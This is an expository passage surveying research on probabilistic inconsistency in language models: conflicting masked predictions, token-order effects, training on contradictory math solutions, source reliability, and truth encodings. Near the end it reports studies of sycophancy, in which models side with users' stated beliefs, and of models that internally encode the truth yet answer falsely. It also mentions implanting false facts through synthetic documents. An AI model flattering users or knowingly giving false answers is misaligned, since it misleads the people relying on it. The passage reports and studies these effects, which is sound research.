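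These extra probabilities make conflicts possible, but the training loss penalizes those conflicts. Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, proves that a masked model with the lowest possible loss would have no conflicts. The text's own frequencies all come from one distribution over texts, so a model that matches every one of them must be consistent. If two masked predictions conflict, at least one differs from the text's frequencies, which raises the loss whenever that context comes up in training. According to Kim, conflicts can remain because the model has limited capacity, training covers only some of the possible ways of hiding words, or the optimization is imperfect.

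### Measured conflicts in masked models

Conflicts were common in trained models. Young and colleagues gave T5-11B two nearly identical masked sentences to compare the probabilities it assigned to a pair of two-word phrases. Which phrase the model rated more probable depended on which word was hidden.

They then tested Google's UL2-20B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects. Normally, the model reads the whole question and fills in a blank at the end. In the other versions, Young and colleagues also hid part of the question, such as its last few tokens, and supplied the hidden words as output that the model had already produced. The model had the same words to work with in every version, but two masking patterns led to different answers on 14% of questions on average. (They reported only subjects on which the model got more than 40% right in the normal version.)

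Young and colleagues combined the patterns by taking the answer with the highest probability under any of them, and accuracy often rose considerably. At least some of the conflicts were therefore mistakes the model could have avoided with what it had already learned.

Young and colleagues tested RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 7,431 sets of four phrases like "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs", along with each set's surrounding text. The model makes eight predictions about each set, and if they fit one probability distribution, any seven determine the eighth. The calculated value and the model's own value differed by 0.84 in log probability for the smaller RoBERTa and 0.79 for the larger one, so one was typically more than twice the other. Some of the calculated values were above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

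In *CONTESTS*, Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024) had models fill two neighboring blanks in both orders and compared the resulting probabilities for each word pair. All seven masked models showed a statistically significant difference between the orders on both news articles and Wikipedia text. The differences were typically close to zero but varied widely between word pairs. In plots, they varied less in larger masked models, but a regression across models indicated the opposite.

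These models are now mostly of historical interest, but masked training is still used in diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. *From Interface to Inference* (2026) describes how developers have scaled such models from 7 billion to 100 billion parameters.

These models also still assign conflicting probabilities to the same text when they score it in different orders. In *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, Yao (2026) had one of them, LLaDA-2.1-mini, score a 128-token continuation of each of 1,000 web passages in six orders. The average log probability per token was −3.00 when the model went from left to right and −3.49 when it always took the least expected token first. Over 128 tokens, the difference is about 63 nats, so the probability of the same text typically changed by a factor of around $10^{27}$ between these two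 orders. The orders differed only within blocks of 32 tokens, and freer reordering might have produced larger gaps.

So a contradiction can raise the loss and still survive large-scale training, because the penalty for each conflict is spread over a huge number of rare contexts, as in the two-prompt calculation.

### Coherent before any training

A left-to-right model has exactly as many free probabilities as a joint distribution, so its predictions can't conflict in this way. Young and colleagues point out that this is true of any left-to-right model, even an untrained one.

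Suppose random starting weights give "brown" a probability of 0.3, and "cats" a probability of 0.9 after "brown" and 0.2 after "white". Multiplying along each path gives 0.27 for "brown cats", 0.03 for "brown dogs", 0.14 for "white cats" and 0.56 for "white dogs". These add up to 1, and all other probabilities follow from them. For example, the probability that "brown" came before "cats" is 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. Any other three numbers between 0 and 1 would also have produced a valid distribution. (With texts of varying length, the model must also be certain to stop eventually.)

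A model's probabilities over strings are therefore coherent even before pretraining, so the next-token loss has no violations of this coherence to penalize. But coherence over strings does not guarantee coherence over propositions, as Asher and Bhar pointed out. A valid distribution over strings can give "yes" a probability of 0.99 after both "Did it rain on Tuesday?" and "Was Tuesday dry?"

The same mismatch can occur when someone asks the model about its own distribution. The prompt "Which word is most likely to come before 'cats'?" is a new string with its own free probabilities, so the answer need not agree with the 0.66 calculated above. (Models fail to answer reversed questions for a similar reason.) The use of separate prompts also explains another of Wagner and colleagues' results. They described the fill-in task in prompts to Meta's Llama 2, a family of left-to-right models. All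 six versions gave significantly different probabilities for the two orders on Wikipedia text, and five did on news articles. Each step of each order used a different prompt, so the counting argument did not rule out a conflict.

*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* examines the related assumption that describing a group in a prompt works like conditioning on membership of that group. If it did, a model's estimates for the parts of a population, weighted by their sizes, would add up to its estimate for the whole. Coherence over strings doesn't guarantee this, because each description is a separate context. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths found that the probability judgments of models trained to predict the next word often broke the rules of probability, in some of the same systematic ways that people's judgments do.

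### Forward, backward and shuffled text

Although a left-to-right model can't contradict itself over strings, it can contradict a second model that learned the same texts in a different order. In theory, the order shouldn't matter. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that for any probability distribution $P$ over texts and any order $\sigma$ of the $n$ tokens,

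$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P\bigl(x_{\sigma(i)}\mid x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(i-1)}\bigr)=-\frac1n\ln P(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

Each term on the left is the log of a ratio between the probability of the first $i$ tokens in that order and the probability of the first $i-1$. Adding the terms cancels everything except the probability of the whole text, which doesn't depend on the order.

*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) gives an example using the 81 products of two one-digit numbers from 1 to 9. When an ideal predictor reads "3 × 4 = 12" forward, its loss is 2.2 nats on each factor and zero on the product, because the factors determine the product. When it reads backward, its loss is 1.91 nats on the 2, 1.10 on the 1, 1.39 on the 4 and zero on the 3. The total is 4.39 nats in both directions, up to rounding.

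The minimum loss is thus the same in every order, so any difference between two models' expected losses on the same text is a difference in excess loss. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style network with about 405 million parameters on web text in each direction. The loss was 2.880 forward and 2.902 backward in English, and 2.788 forward and 2.862 backward in French. The backward models therefore had excess loss of at least 0.022 nats per token in English and 0.074 in French.

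Luo and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons, including this one, did not fully meet the conditions of the proof. Some left out the marker at the start of the text, so the forward and backward models were not scored on the same tokens. Others built a new tokenizer from reversed text, which splits words differently. (Papadopoulos and colleagues had tried this as an extra check and reported that it made little difference.)

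To avoid these problems, Luo and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. They trained models of three sizes on three token orders, with three sets of starting weights for each combination. The orders were forward, backward and one fixed shuffle that they applied to every window of text. All the models used the same tokenizer and trained on the same windows in the same sequence. They then compared the models' perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, on 9,413 passages held back from training.

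The table shows the size of the average difference in perplexity, divided by the standard deviation of the difference across passages. The last column compares forward models that differ only in their starting weights.

| Parameters | Forward vs. backward | Forward vs. shuffled | Forward vs. forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 0.19 | 2.38 | 0.31 |
| 355 million | 0.42 | 2.06 | 0.04 |
| 774 million | 0.67 | 2.15 | 0.14 |

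Forward models had lower perplexity than backward models at every size. But in the smallest models, the gap was no bigger than the gap caused by different starting weights, so the evidence for an effect of direction comes mainly from the two larger sizes. Even at those sizes, the passages that were hard for forward models were also hard for backward models (the correlation was 0.995), and their scores did not differ significantly on a test of distinguishing real neuroscience results from altered ones.

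The shuffled models had much higher loss at every size. A fixed shuffle doesn't change the minimum possible loss, so all of their extra loss was reducible, but it remained after five passes through the training data.

Luo and colleagues attribute the gaps to attention, the mechanism the network uses to draw on earlier tokens. The forward and backward models attended most to the nearest tokens and to those at the far end of the window. The shuffled models spread their attention more evenly, particularly in the early and middle layers, presumably because the shuffle had scattered words that belong together. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers compared attention patterns without altering them, so they did not establish that the patterns caused the gaps.

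Papadopoulos and colleagues propose that some patterns are harder to compute in one direction, much as factoring a number is harder than multiplying its factors. Luo and colleagues object that experiments with factoring reverse the problem itself as well as the order of the tokens. The gap between the two directions did not shrink as models grew in either study. It was much smaller in Papadopoulos and colleagues' smallest models (about 5 million parameters) than in their larger ones, and it widened slightly with each increase in size in Luo and colleagues' models.

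## Training corpora that answer the same problem in contradictory ways

When a corpus solves the same problem correctly in one text and incorrectly in another, the predictor with the lowest loss reproduces both solutions. If a network favors the correct one, that preference must come from how it learns. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) looked for such a preference by training transformers from scratch on contradictory mathematics.

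### Two solutions to every problem

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice in the same words, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one example, the correct solution simplifies $6x+15-4x$ to $2x+15$ and the wrong one simplifies it to $2x+11$.

That wrong solution contains a random error that can't be predicted from the problem. A second version of the corpus has what Krestnikov calls coherent errors. All the wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule, such as expanding every $a(b+c)$ as $ab+c$ instead of $ab+ac$.

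In both versions, a correct and a wrong solution follow each problem equally often, so the lowest-loss prediction is an even split. If a model gives the correct solution a probability of $s$ and all wrong solutions together $1-s$, its excess loss per solution is at least

$$-\tfrac12\ln\bigl[4s(1-s)\bigr].$$

This penalty is zero at $s=0.5$, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the contradiction in the corpus. The penalty is 0.016 nats at $s=0.59$ and 0.511 nats at $s=0.9$, and it grows without limit as $s$ approaches 1. The loss therefore barely penalizes a slight preference for correct solutions but heavily penalizes a model that always solves the problems correctly.

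### Counting every wrong answer

Researchers usually test whether a model prefers correct answers by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer, but this comparison can show a preference where none exists. Suppose half the answers in a corpus are correct and the other half contain random errors, which take four forms equally often. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.125, so it favors neither right answers nor wrong ones overall. But when the correct answer is compared with any one wrong answer, it is more likely and has 80% of their combined probability.

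Krestnikov instead adds up every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for the problem. If the model gives the correct solution a probability of $c$ and the $N$ possible wrong ones probabilities of $w_1,\dots,w_N$, the correct solution's share is

$$\frac{c}{c+w_1+\dots+w_N}.$$

Each problem in the main corpus has 12 possible random errors on average. The neutral value is 50%, whether a model has memorized the particular error in the corpus or spreads its probability over all the possible ones.

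The table shows percentages averaged over four training runs. "Pair accuracy" is how often the model assigns the correct solution a higher per-token probability than the wrong one in the corpus.

| Parameters | Random errors: share against all errors | Random errors: share against the one in the corpus | Random errors: pair accuracy | One false rule: share | One false rule: share at equal length |
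|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

With random errors, the largest of these models gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, 9 points above the neutral 50%. The two comparisons with a single error put that share 27.6 and 37.4 points above neutral, so they exaggerated the preference three- to fourfold. On a second corpus, which gave each problem either a correct or a wrong solution, the correct solution's share was 59.4% in a model with 86 million parameters.

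The smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on the main corpus, but their low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. Krestnikov also trained models on a related corpus with no wrong solutions, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million, because the smallest models gave a lot of probability to wrong answers they had never seen. So a slight preference in the small models could have gone undetected. On the second corpus, the preference was already visible at 12 million parameters, with a share of 57.6%.

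The 59.0% also depends on the network not having fully learned its training text. Judging by the averages, the largest model gave roughly 59% to the correct solution, 17% to the wrong solution in the corpus and 24% to wrong solutions not in the corpus. Memorizing which error went with which problem would have lowered the training loss, and a model that reached the minimum loss would split evenly between the correct solution and the corpus's wrong one.

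With one false rule, the correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8%. Splitting can't distort these figures, since the rule produces only one wrong solution per problem. But differences in length can distort them, because the false solutions were 0.58 tokens shorter on average and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. When Krestnikov counted only problems whose solutions had equal length, the shares rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%. Krestnikov has withdrawn an earlier draft's explanation that the shares were low because the false rules were simple.

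Models also did not favor correct text over consistent errors in ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text gave the original paragraph a higher probability in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs.

### Two tests that failed and one exception

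Krestnikov started from the idea that training compresses text. One correct method covers all the problems, while random errors have to be memorized one by one, so a network might favor whichever set of answers has the shorter description. If so, the network should give the correct answers more probability when the competing false system is more complicated. The first version of the paper relied on an experiment that seemed to confirm this.

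In that experiment, the corpus had several false rules for each type of problem, assigned at random. Going from one rule to two raised the pair accuracy of models with 3.5 million parameters from 47% to 79%, but the correct answer's share against all the errors barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. With ten rules, pair accuracy reached 90% while the share fell to 38.7%.

A later test used a single rule that added an offset to a product, taking the offset from a fixed table. As the table grew from 1 entry to 64, the correct answer's share against the wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% at 86 million parameters. Its share against every answer the rule could have given fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over the answers the entries would give, so it appears to prefer the truth when the correct answer is compared with just one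 of them.

Krestnikov now treats both experiments as negative controls that show how much the pairwise measures can rise without a change in preference. In the current version, Krestnikov also withdraws the claims that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system and that it appears at every model size.

The offset experiment also produced the one exception to the finding about coherent errors. With a one-entry table, the false rule adds the same number every time, so it is completely consistent. Yet the correct answer's share was above 50% in every run, averaging 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters and 55.6% at 86 million. The rule changes only the first multiplication in a solution and leaves the other steps correct. What the network learns from those correct steps may make it less likely to favor the false one, but Krestnikov has not tested this.

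Two of Krestnikov's other results are compatible with that explanation. When the texts with coherent errors included checks that depended on other kinds of problem, pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% at 3.5 million parameters and from 51.4% to 60.5% at 86 million. Pair accuracy on derivatives also rose, from 35% to 56%, when correct problems of other types made up a quarter of the corpus, but the gain was smaller when they made up half. Krestnikov did not measure the share against all errors in either case, so these results are weaker evidence than the main comparison.

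### A false answer that the model can predict

A cleaner test of predictability keeps the same set of possible wrong answers, about 17.5 per problem, and changes only how one is chosen. In the first version, the choice is random. In the second, one digit of a number in the problem determines which of ten offsets the wrong answer uses, so a model can learn to predict it. In the third, the sum of all the numbers in the problem determines the choice, and none of the models learned this rule.

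Krestnikov ran this test on larger models with the newer Qwen3 architecture and scored them on problems absent from the training text. The table gives the correct answer's share, in percent, for answers of equal length. The row for one false rule compares the correct answer with that rule's single wrong answer.

| How the corpus picks the wrong answer | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
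|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| By the sum of all numbers | 56.1 | 54.8 | – | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| By one digit | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| One false rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| No wrong answers | 97.9 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 99.0 |

The correct answer's share was about 5 to 7 percentage points above neutral when the wrong answer was random, and 5 to 7 points below when one digit predicted the wrong answer. When the cue was the sum of two or three digits, which the models learned less well, the share was between 47.6% and 49.2%.

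A share below 50% doesn't mean that the models preferred the false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit selected. Much of the remaining probability was on other wrong answers, so the models may have been less sure of the arithmetic. The corpora also contained different problems, and Krestnikov kept only the ratios between probabilities, which can't distinguish a shift toward the false answer from a general loss of confidence.

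The preference over random errors did not grow with size, although the largest model had more than seven times as many parameters as the smallest. This is limited evidence about scale, because all the training runs were short and most of the figures for the three largest sizes come from two runs each. Architecture may also matter, since a GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters had a share of 51.2% with random errors, compared with 56.8% for the Qwen3 model of nearly the same size.

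### What shared parameters favor

These results suggest that shared parameters favor answers that follow a learnable pattern, whether or not they are true. Weight changes that help a network produce one correct solution also help it with other problems that need the same method. Weight changes that fit a false rule carry over just as much to other problems answered with that rule, but those that fit random errors don't, because the errors have no method in common.

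The account fits the main contrast between random and coherent errors, but it doesn't explain the result of the offset experiment. The networks learned the longer tables less well, which should have raised the correct answer's share, but the share did not rise. Krestnikov did not measure how training on one problem changed predictions for another, so the mechanism remains a guess.

Even where a model prefers correct solutions, the preference makes its answers only slightly more consistent. If a model samples a correct solution 59% of the time, two attempts at the same problem will produce one right and one wrong solution 48% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that is right half the time.

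How a user samples answers from the model can matter much more. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model trained on an expert who makes random errors can outperform that expert if sampling favors the most probable outputs strongly enough. In the example with four possible errors, always taking the most probable answer gives the correct one, even though the model does not favor answers for being correct. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) notes that with several experts, this works if their errors are uncorrelated.

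When Krestnikov's models with 86 million parameters always took the most probable next token, they solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on coherent ones. The gap was at least 10 points at every model size, including sizes at which the share showed no preference. A model trained on random errors can thus give consistent answers while its probabilities still reflect the contradictions in its training text.

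Popular misconceptions probably resemble coherent errors more than random ones, because many writers make the same mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models that have only been pretrained may reproduce factual errors from their training text, and that later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Frequency, style and source

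When a training corpus contains two coherent systems, the model usually assigns higher probability to the more common one. In Krestnikov's smallest models, the false solution was more probable in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

Random errors have to be far more common to have the same effect. With four different random errors for each correct solution, a model that reproduced the frequencies would give the correct one 20% of the probability. The models with 86 million parameters gave it 31.4%, counting only solutions of equal length. They still gave random errors less probability than their frequency would predict, but wrong solutions together received most of the probability.

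Frequency also matters in ordinary pretraining. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact occurs in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, and that this relationship emerges early. What a model has already learned may affect how much repetition a new claim needs. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in models by training them further on synthetic documents. Models typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents before they began to answer in line with a false fact, and more when the fact was less plausible.

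When two conflicting claims are equally common in the training data, their style can affect which one a model assigns higher probability. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people. For each person, five texts in one style gave one set of facts, such as a birthplace and a university, and five texts in another style gave a different set. They trained Meta's LLaMA-2-7B further on these texts, then measured which version of each fact the model assigned higher probability in short, plain test sentences.

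The model favored the newspaper-style version over the novel-style version in 63.9% of tests and over the social-media version in 60.7%. It favored correctly spelled texts over misspelled ones in 59.5%. Writing the test sentences in the style of a novel did not help the novel's version, as the newspaper's still won 64.8% of the time. In Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. (Each fact had only two versions, so the splitting problem that Krestnikov identified does not arise here.)

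A model could reach the lowest loss by associating each style with its own facts, as in Dragonevskiy's example of two writers. Neither set of training texts contained the plain test sentences, so the preference reflects how the network generalizes.

Li and colleagues suspected that models learn to favor features that tend to accompany claims the rest of the text supports. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, extra biographies with no named source backed one group's version more often than the other's. The other people had only one biography from each group.

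When the extra biographies backed both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference between the groups' claims about the remaining people. When they mostly backed one group, the model favored that group's claims about the remaining people too, even though no other text supported those claims. The model could also learn to favor the better-supported group when the only difference between the sources was whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

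The same method removed the model's preference for newspapers over novels when the extra biographies supported both equally, and reversed it when they supported the novels nine times out of ten. This is fairly direct evidence that, through shared parameters, a preference for a source learned from some claims can affect how the model treats others. But the network learned which source agreed with most of the other texts, so it would presumably learn to favor an unreliable source if most of them repeated that source's errors. Li and colleagues ran the experiment on models that had already been pretrained, and did not test whether preferences form the same way during pretraining.

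Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a related effect that did not show up in the loss. They trained a Pythia model on statements that linked made-up names to famous people, and on questions and answers about those names. Each statement began with one of two random strings. Statements with the first string were always consistent with the answers, and statements with the second never were.

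They then trained the model on new statements, each with one of the two strings, but no questions. When the model later answered questions about the new names, it used the statements with the reliable string more, although the training losses on the two kinds of statement were almost identical. The effect was small but grew with model size. On one test, the model did better with a string it had not seen before than with the reliable one, a result Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain.

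### Where two answers compete inside the network

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied what happens inside a network that has learned two conflicting facts. They invented 2,000 people and wrote a biography of each. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography that contradicted the first about the person's university or employer. They then further trained four existing models, with 1.2 to 4 billion parameters, on these texts. For comparison, they also trained models without the contradictory biographies.

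The models gave the answer from the second biography for between 486 and 503 of the 1,000 people. This is about half, as one would expect when two claims are equally common and nothing about the text favors either.

Pham and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a network's intermediate state after each layer into a prediction of the next token. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers numbered 0 to 47, predictions grew more certain at the same pace up to layer 40 whether or not the training text contained contradictions. After that, the predictions of the model trained without contradictions became almost fully certain, while the other model's became less certain as probability moved to competing answers. The other three architectures followed a similar pattern in their last few layers. The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, so it could have missed earlier signs of the conflict.

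Pham and colleagues tested which parts of the network determined the answer by amplifying the 30 attention heads (the separate units that make up each attention layer) that contributed most to the answer the model had not given. This switched the answer in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. With real-world facts and counterfactual alternatives, the same change switched the answer in 48% to 78% of cases. In these real-world conflicts, fewer of the heads contributed to only one of the two answers, possibly because both answers also occur in many other places in the pretraining text.

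Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that might settle conflicts in general, selecting those that contributed strongly in at least half of the invented cases. Intervening on these heads switched the answer in at most 52% of the invented conflicts and 29% of the real ones. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 5% and 3%. They take this as tentative evidence against a general mechanism for resolving contradictions, and suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two facts and the prompt determines which signal is stronger. If so, the network can keep both facts and give a different one in each context.

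## Training text from reliable and unreliable sources

In Krestnikov's corpora, nothing in a problem indicated whether a correct or a wrong solution would follow, so the best prediction gave each the same probability. Real text often contains clues about reliability. A page that has called the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say later that the earth is flat. A model that uses this clue will predict the page better, but it will answer the same question differently depending on what came before.

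Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied a version of this situation that is simple enough to work out mathematically. Unlike Dragonevskiy's two writers, who could be told apart by their style, the only clue here is whether an earlier statement was true, so a model has to know some facts before it can use that clue.

### What a model gains by detecting unreliable text

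Each training text makes two statements, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Churchill's nationality is British". Every subject has $N$ possible answers, one of which is right. With probability $\rho$, both statements give the right answer; otherwise, both answers are random. The two subjects are unrelated, so only the truth of the first statement helps to predict the second.

Suppose a model has memorized all the right answers and must predict the last word. If it ignores the first statement, its best prediction gives the right answer a probability of $\rho+(1-\rho)/N$ and each wrong answer $(1-\rho)/N$. If it checks the first statement and that statement is false, the text must be random, so the model gives every answer a probability of $1/N$. If the statement is true, the text is almost certainly reliable, because a random answer is right only one time in $N$. The model can then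 give the right answer a probability close to 1.

The table shows the loss on the last word in bits (1 bit is 0.693 nats) when $\rho=0.8$ and $N$ is very large.

| Kind of text | Share of texts | Loss if the model ignores the first statement | Loss if it checks the first statement | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both statements true | 80% | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Both answers random | 20% | $\log_2 N + 2.32$ | $\log_2 N$ | 2.32 |

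The average saving is $0.8\times0.32+0.2\times2.32=0.72$ bits, or 0.50 nats. For any $\rho$, the savings on the two kinds of text are $-\log_2\rho$ and $-\log_2(1-\rho)$, so the average is

$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho),$$

which is the binary entropy of $\rho$. It peaks at 1 bit when half the texts are reliable and falls to 0.08 bits when 99% are. With 512 possible answers instead of infinitely many, the saving at $\rho=0.8$ is still about 0.71 bits.

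The predictor with the lowest loss therefore contradicts itself, and the contradiction is unusually large. After "The capital of France is Paris", it gives "British" a probability close to 1 as Churchill's nationality. After "The capital of France is Rome", it gives "British" a probability of 1 in 512, the same as every other answer. The question about Churchill is the same in both texts, but requiring the same prediction in both would eliminate the whole reduction in loss, as with the two goldfish prompts.

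### Consistent at first, contradictory later

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on such texts. Most of their experiments used one layer, 512 subjects and $\rho=0.99$. Within 1,000 training steps, the networks had memorized the right answers. At this stage they gave those answers a probability close to 1 whether or not the first statement was true, so their answers were consistent.

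After about 7,500 steps, or roughly a million texts, this changed abruptly. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activations, could now distinguish true texts from false ones. At about the same time, the probability of the right answer after a false statement began to fall. Further training had lowered the loss by making the network's answers depend on the source. The change happened later when false texts were rarer. It still happened when they made up only one text in a thousand, but not when there were none.

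When the network reaches the second subject, its attention layer combines what it has learned about the two parts of the first statement. The first subject contributes a prediction of its correct answer, and the answer in the text contributes roughly the negative of itself, so the two cancel if the statement is true and leave a remainder if it is false. A normalization step then rescales the total to a fixed length. Rescaling strengthens the prediction for the second subject when the remainder is small, but a large remainder takes up much of the fixed length, which leaves that prediction weaker and the probabilities flatter.

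Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same order of events when they trained more conventional transformers, with two to nine layers, on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false. They say their account is one possible mechanism and probably not the only one.

### Whether false statements cluster in real text

Models gain from checking earlier statements only if false statements tend to occur together. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such clustering in *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that labels whether events mentioned in articles happened. They kept 71,274 events with a definite label, from 2,913 articles. About 2.1% were labeled "certain-false". If these events were scattered at random, 0.044% of event pairs from the same article would consist of two certain-false events. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. The rate of certain-false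 events also varied 23% more between articles than chance would predict.

This is weaker support than it seems, because the annotators judged each event only by what the article said about it. If an article says that a driver braked but was unable to stop in time, the stop counts as certain-false, although the sentence may be accurate. A truthful article about a canceled rocket launch could contain many such events. The figures therefore show that events reported as not happening cluster in articles, but provide little evidence about whether false claims do. False claims probably cluster too, since some sources are much less reliable than others, but the size of the effect in pretraining text is unknown.

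Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on sentences about which language a person speaks. The right answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. This is consistent with the model having learned that false statements tend to appear together, but it may also have learned more generally to continue whatever pattern a prompt sets.

### Encoding the truth and answering otherwise

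A linear probe on the middle and late layers of Llama 3 8B could separate true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues then shifted the model's activations from the average for false sentences toward the average for true ones. This tended to make the right answer more probable, even after false sentences. The model had evidently stored the right answer, but the context reduced its weight.

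A model can encode the truth and still answer falsely. The toy networks encode the truth because doing so helps them predict when a text will be wrong, and nothing in the loss rewards them for giving the true answer when the source would not. "Truth" here means only the answer that occurs most often for a given subject in the training text. If most texts repeated a misconception, a network trained this way would encode the misconception as true.

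In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues trained small transformers on equations from invented sources. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction, so the same equation could have two answers. They then tested each network on sources paired with an operator it had seen only with other sources. The same network gave the true answer for sources that had been truthful about the other operators and the false answer for sources that had not.

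Just before the network answered, linear probes recovered the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases and the false one in 79% to 96%, depending on the source. For comparison, probes for the answer to an unrelated operation succeeded in 45% to 48% and 24% to 25% of cases. The network seems to have computed both answers and used the source to choose between them.

This result depended on truthful sources having something in common. When each source in the training text was truthful about a different set of operators, the network had no general pattern of reliability to learn. It gave false answers on the new operator even for the source that was most often truthful.

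A model's internal encoding of truth can change with the context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model from Google. They included prompts that told the model to give opposite answers, so that the probes would not simply track what it was about to say. They then inserted a scripted conversation in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Afterward, the probes scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, and the model's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to 0%. On general science questions, accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%.

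In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings switched back and forth with the side being argued. The readings changed much less after science fiction stories, and they also changed less in smaller models. Because the readings can depend on the role that the conversation suggests, reading a model's activations is not a reliable way to get a single answer from it.

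### How real models respond to claims in the prompt

Researchers noticed years ago that models repeat falsehoods from their training text and their users. *TruthfulQA* (2021) reported that the large models of the time were much less truthful than people on questions that invite common misconceptions, and predicted that scale alone was unlikely to help. According to Joshi and colleagues, later work found that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters, repeated a user's stated opinion more often as they grew, and more often still after instruction tuning. These results concern older models and were disputed even then. A 2023 test of OpenAI's pretrained models found little or no tendency to repeat users' opinions.

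Current pretrained models tend to side with the user. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, gave three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters a description of a user's background and beliefs, followed by a question on politics, philosophy or language research. Before any tuning, the models sided with the user in 71% to 72% of their clear answers, where 50% would be neutral. After all stages of tuning, they did so in 91.7% to 93.5%.

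On questions with right answers, who makes a claim also affects how much weight a model gives it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested four pretrained models and nine tuned versions of them. They inserted a sentence naming one option before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it moved the odds toward that option. Every pretrained model gave more weight to a professor who specialized in the topic than to a stranger who was almost always wrong. Across ten comparisons of this kind, repeated with different models and datasets, the direction was the same in the pretrained model and its final tuned version in 196 of 200 cases.

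Before tuning, the source had a modest effect. The odds of a wrong option were about 2.7 times as high after the professor's claim as after a sentence that merely mentioned the option ("One of the listed options is B"). The unreliable stranger's claim had about the same effect as the mention.

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (July 2026), Du, Wastl and colleagues worded each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways. After the claim that London is the capital of France, for example, they asked a model whether London was the capital and, separately, whether Paris was. They analyzed 16 pretrained and instruction-tuned models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and for each model they used only facts it got right without the false claim.

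Across the models, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were unusually persuasive, as were appeals to authority, formal language and sentences phrased as if for a child. Claims were less persuasive when they were hedged, phrased as questions or attributed to someone's brother. The main measure was how often a model's answers to both questions followed the claim, out of the cases where they consistently followed either the claim or the original fact. It therefore left out cases where a model said yes to both London and Paris, which are also contradictions.

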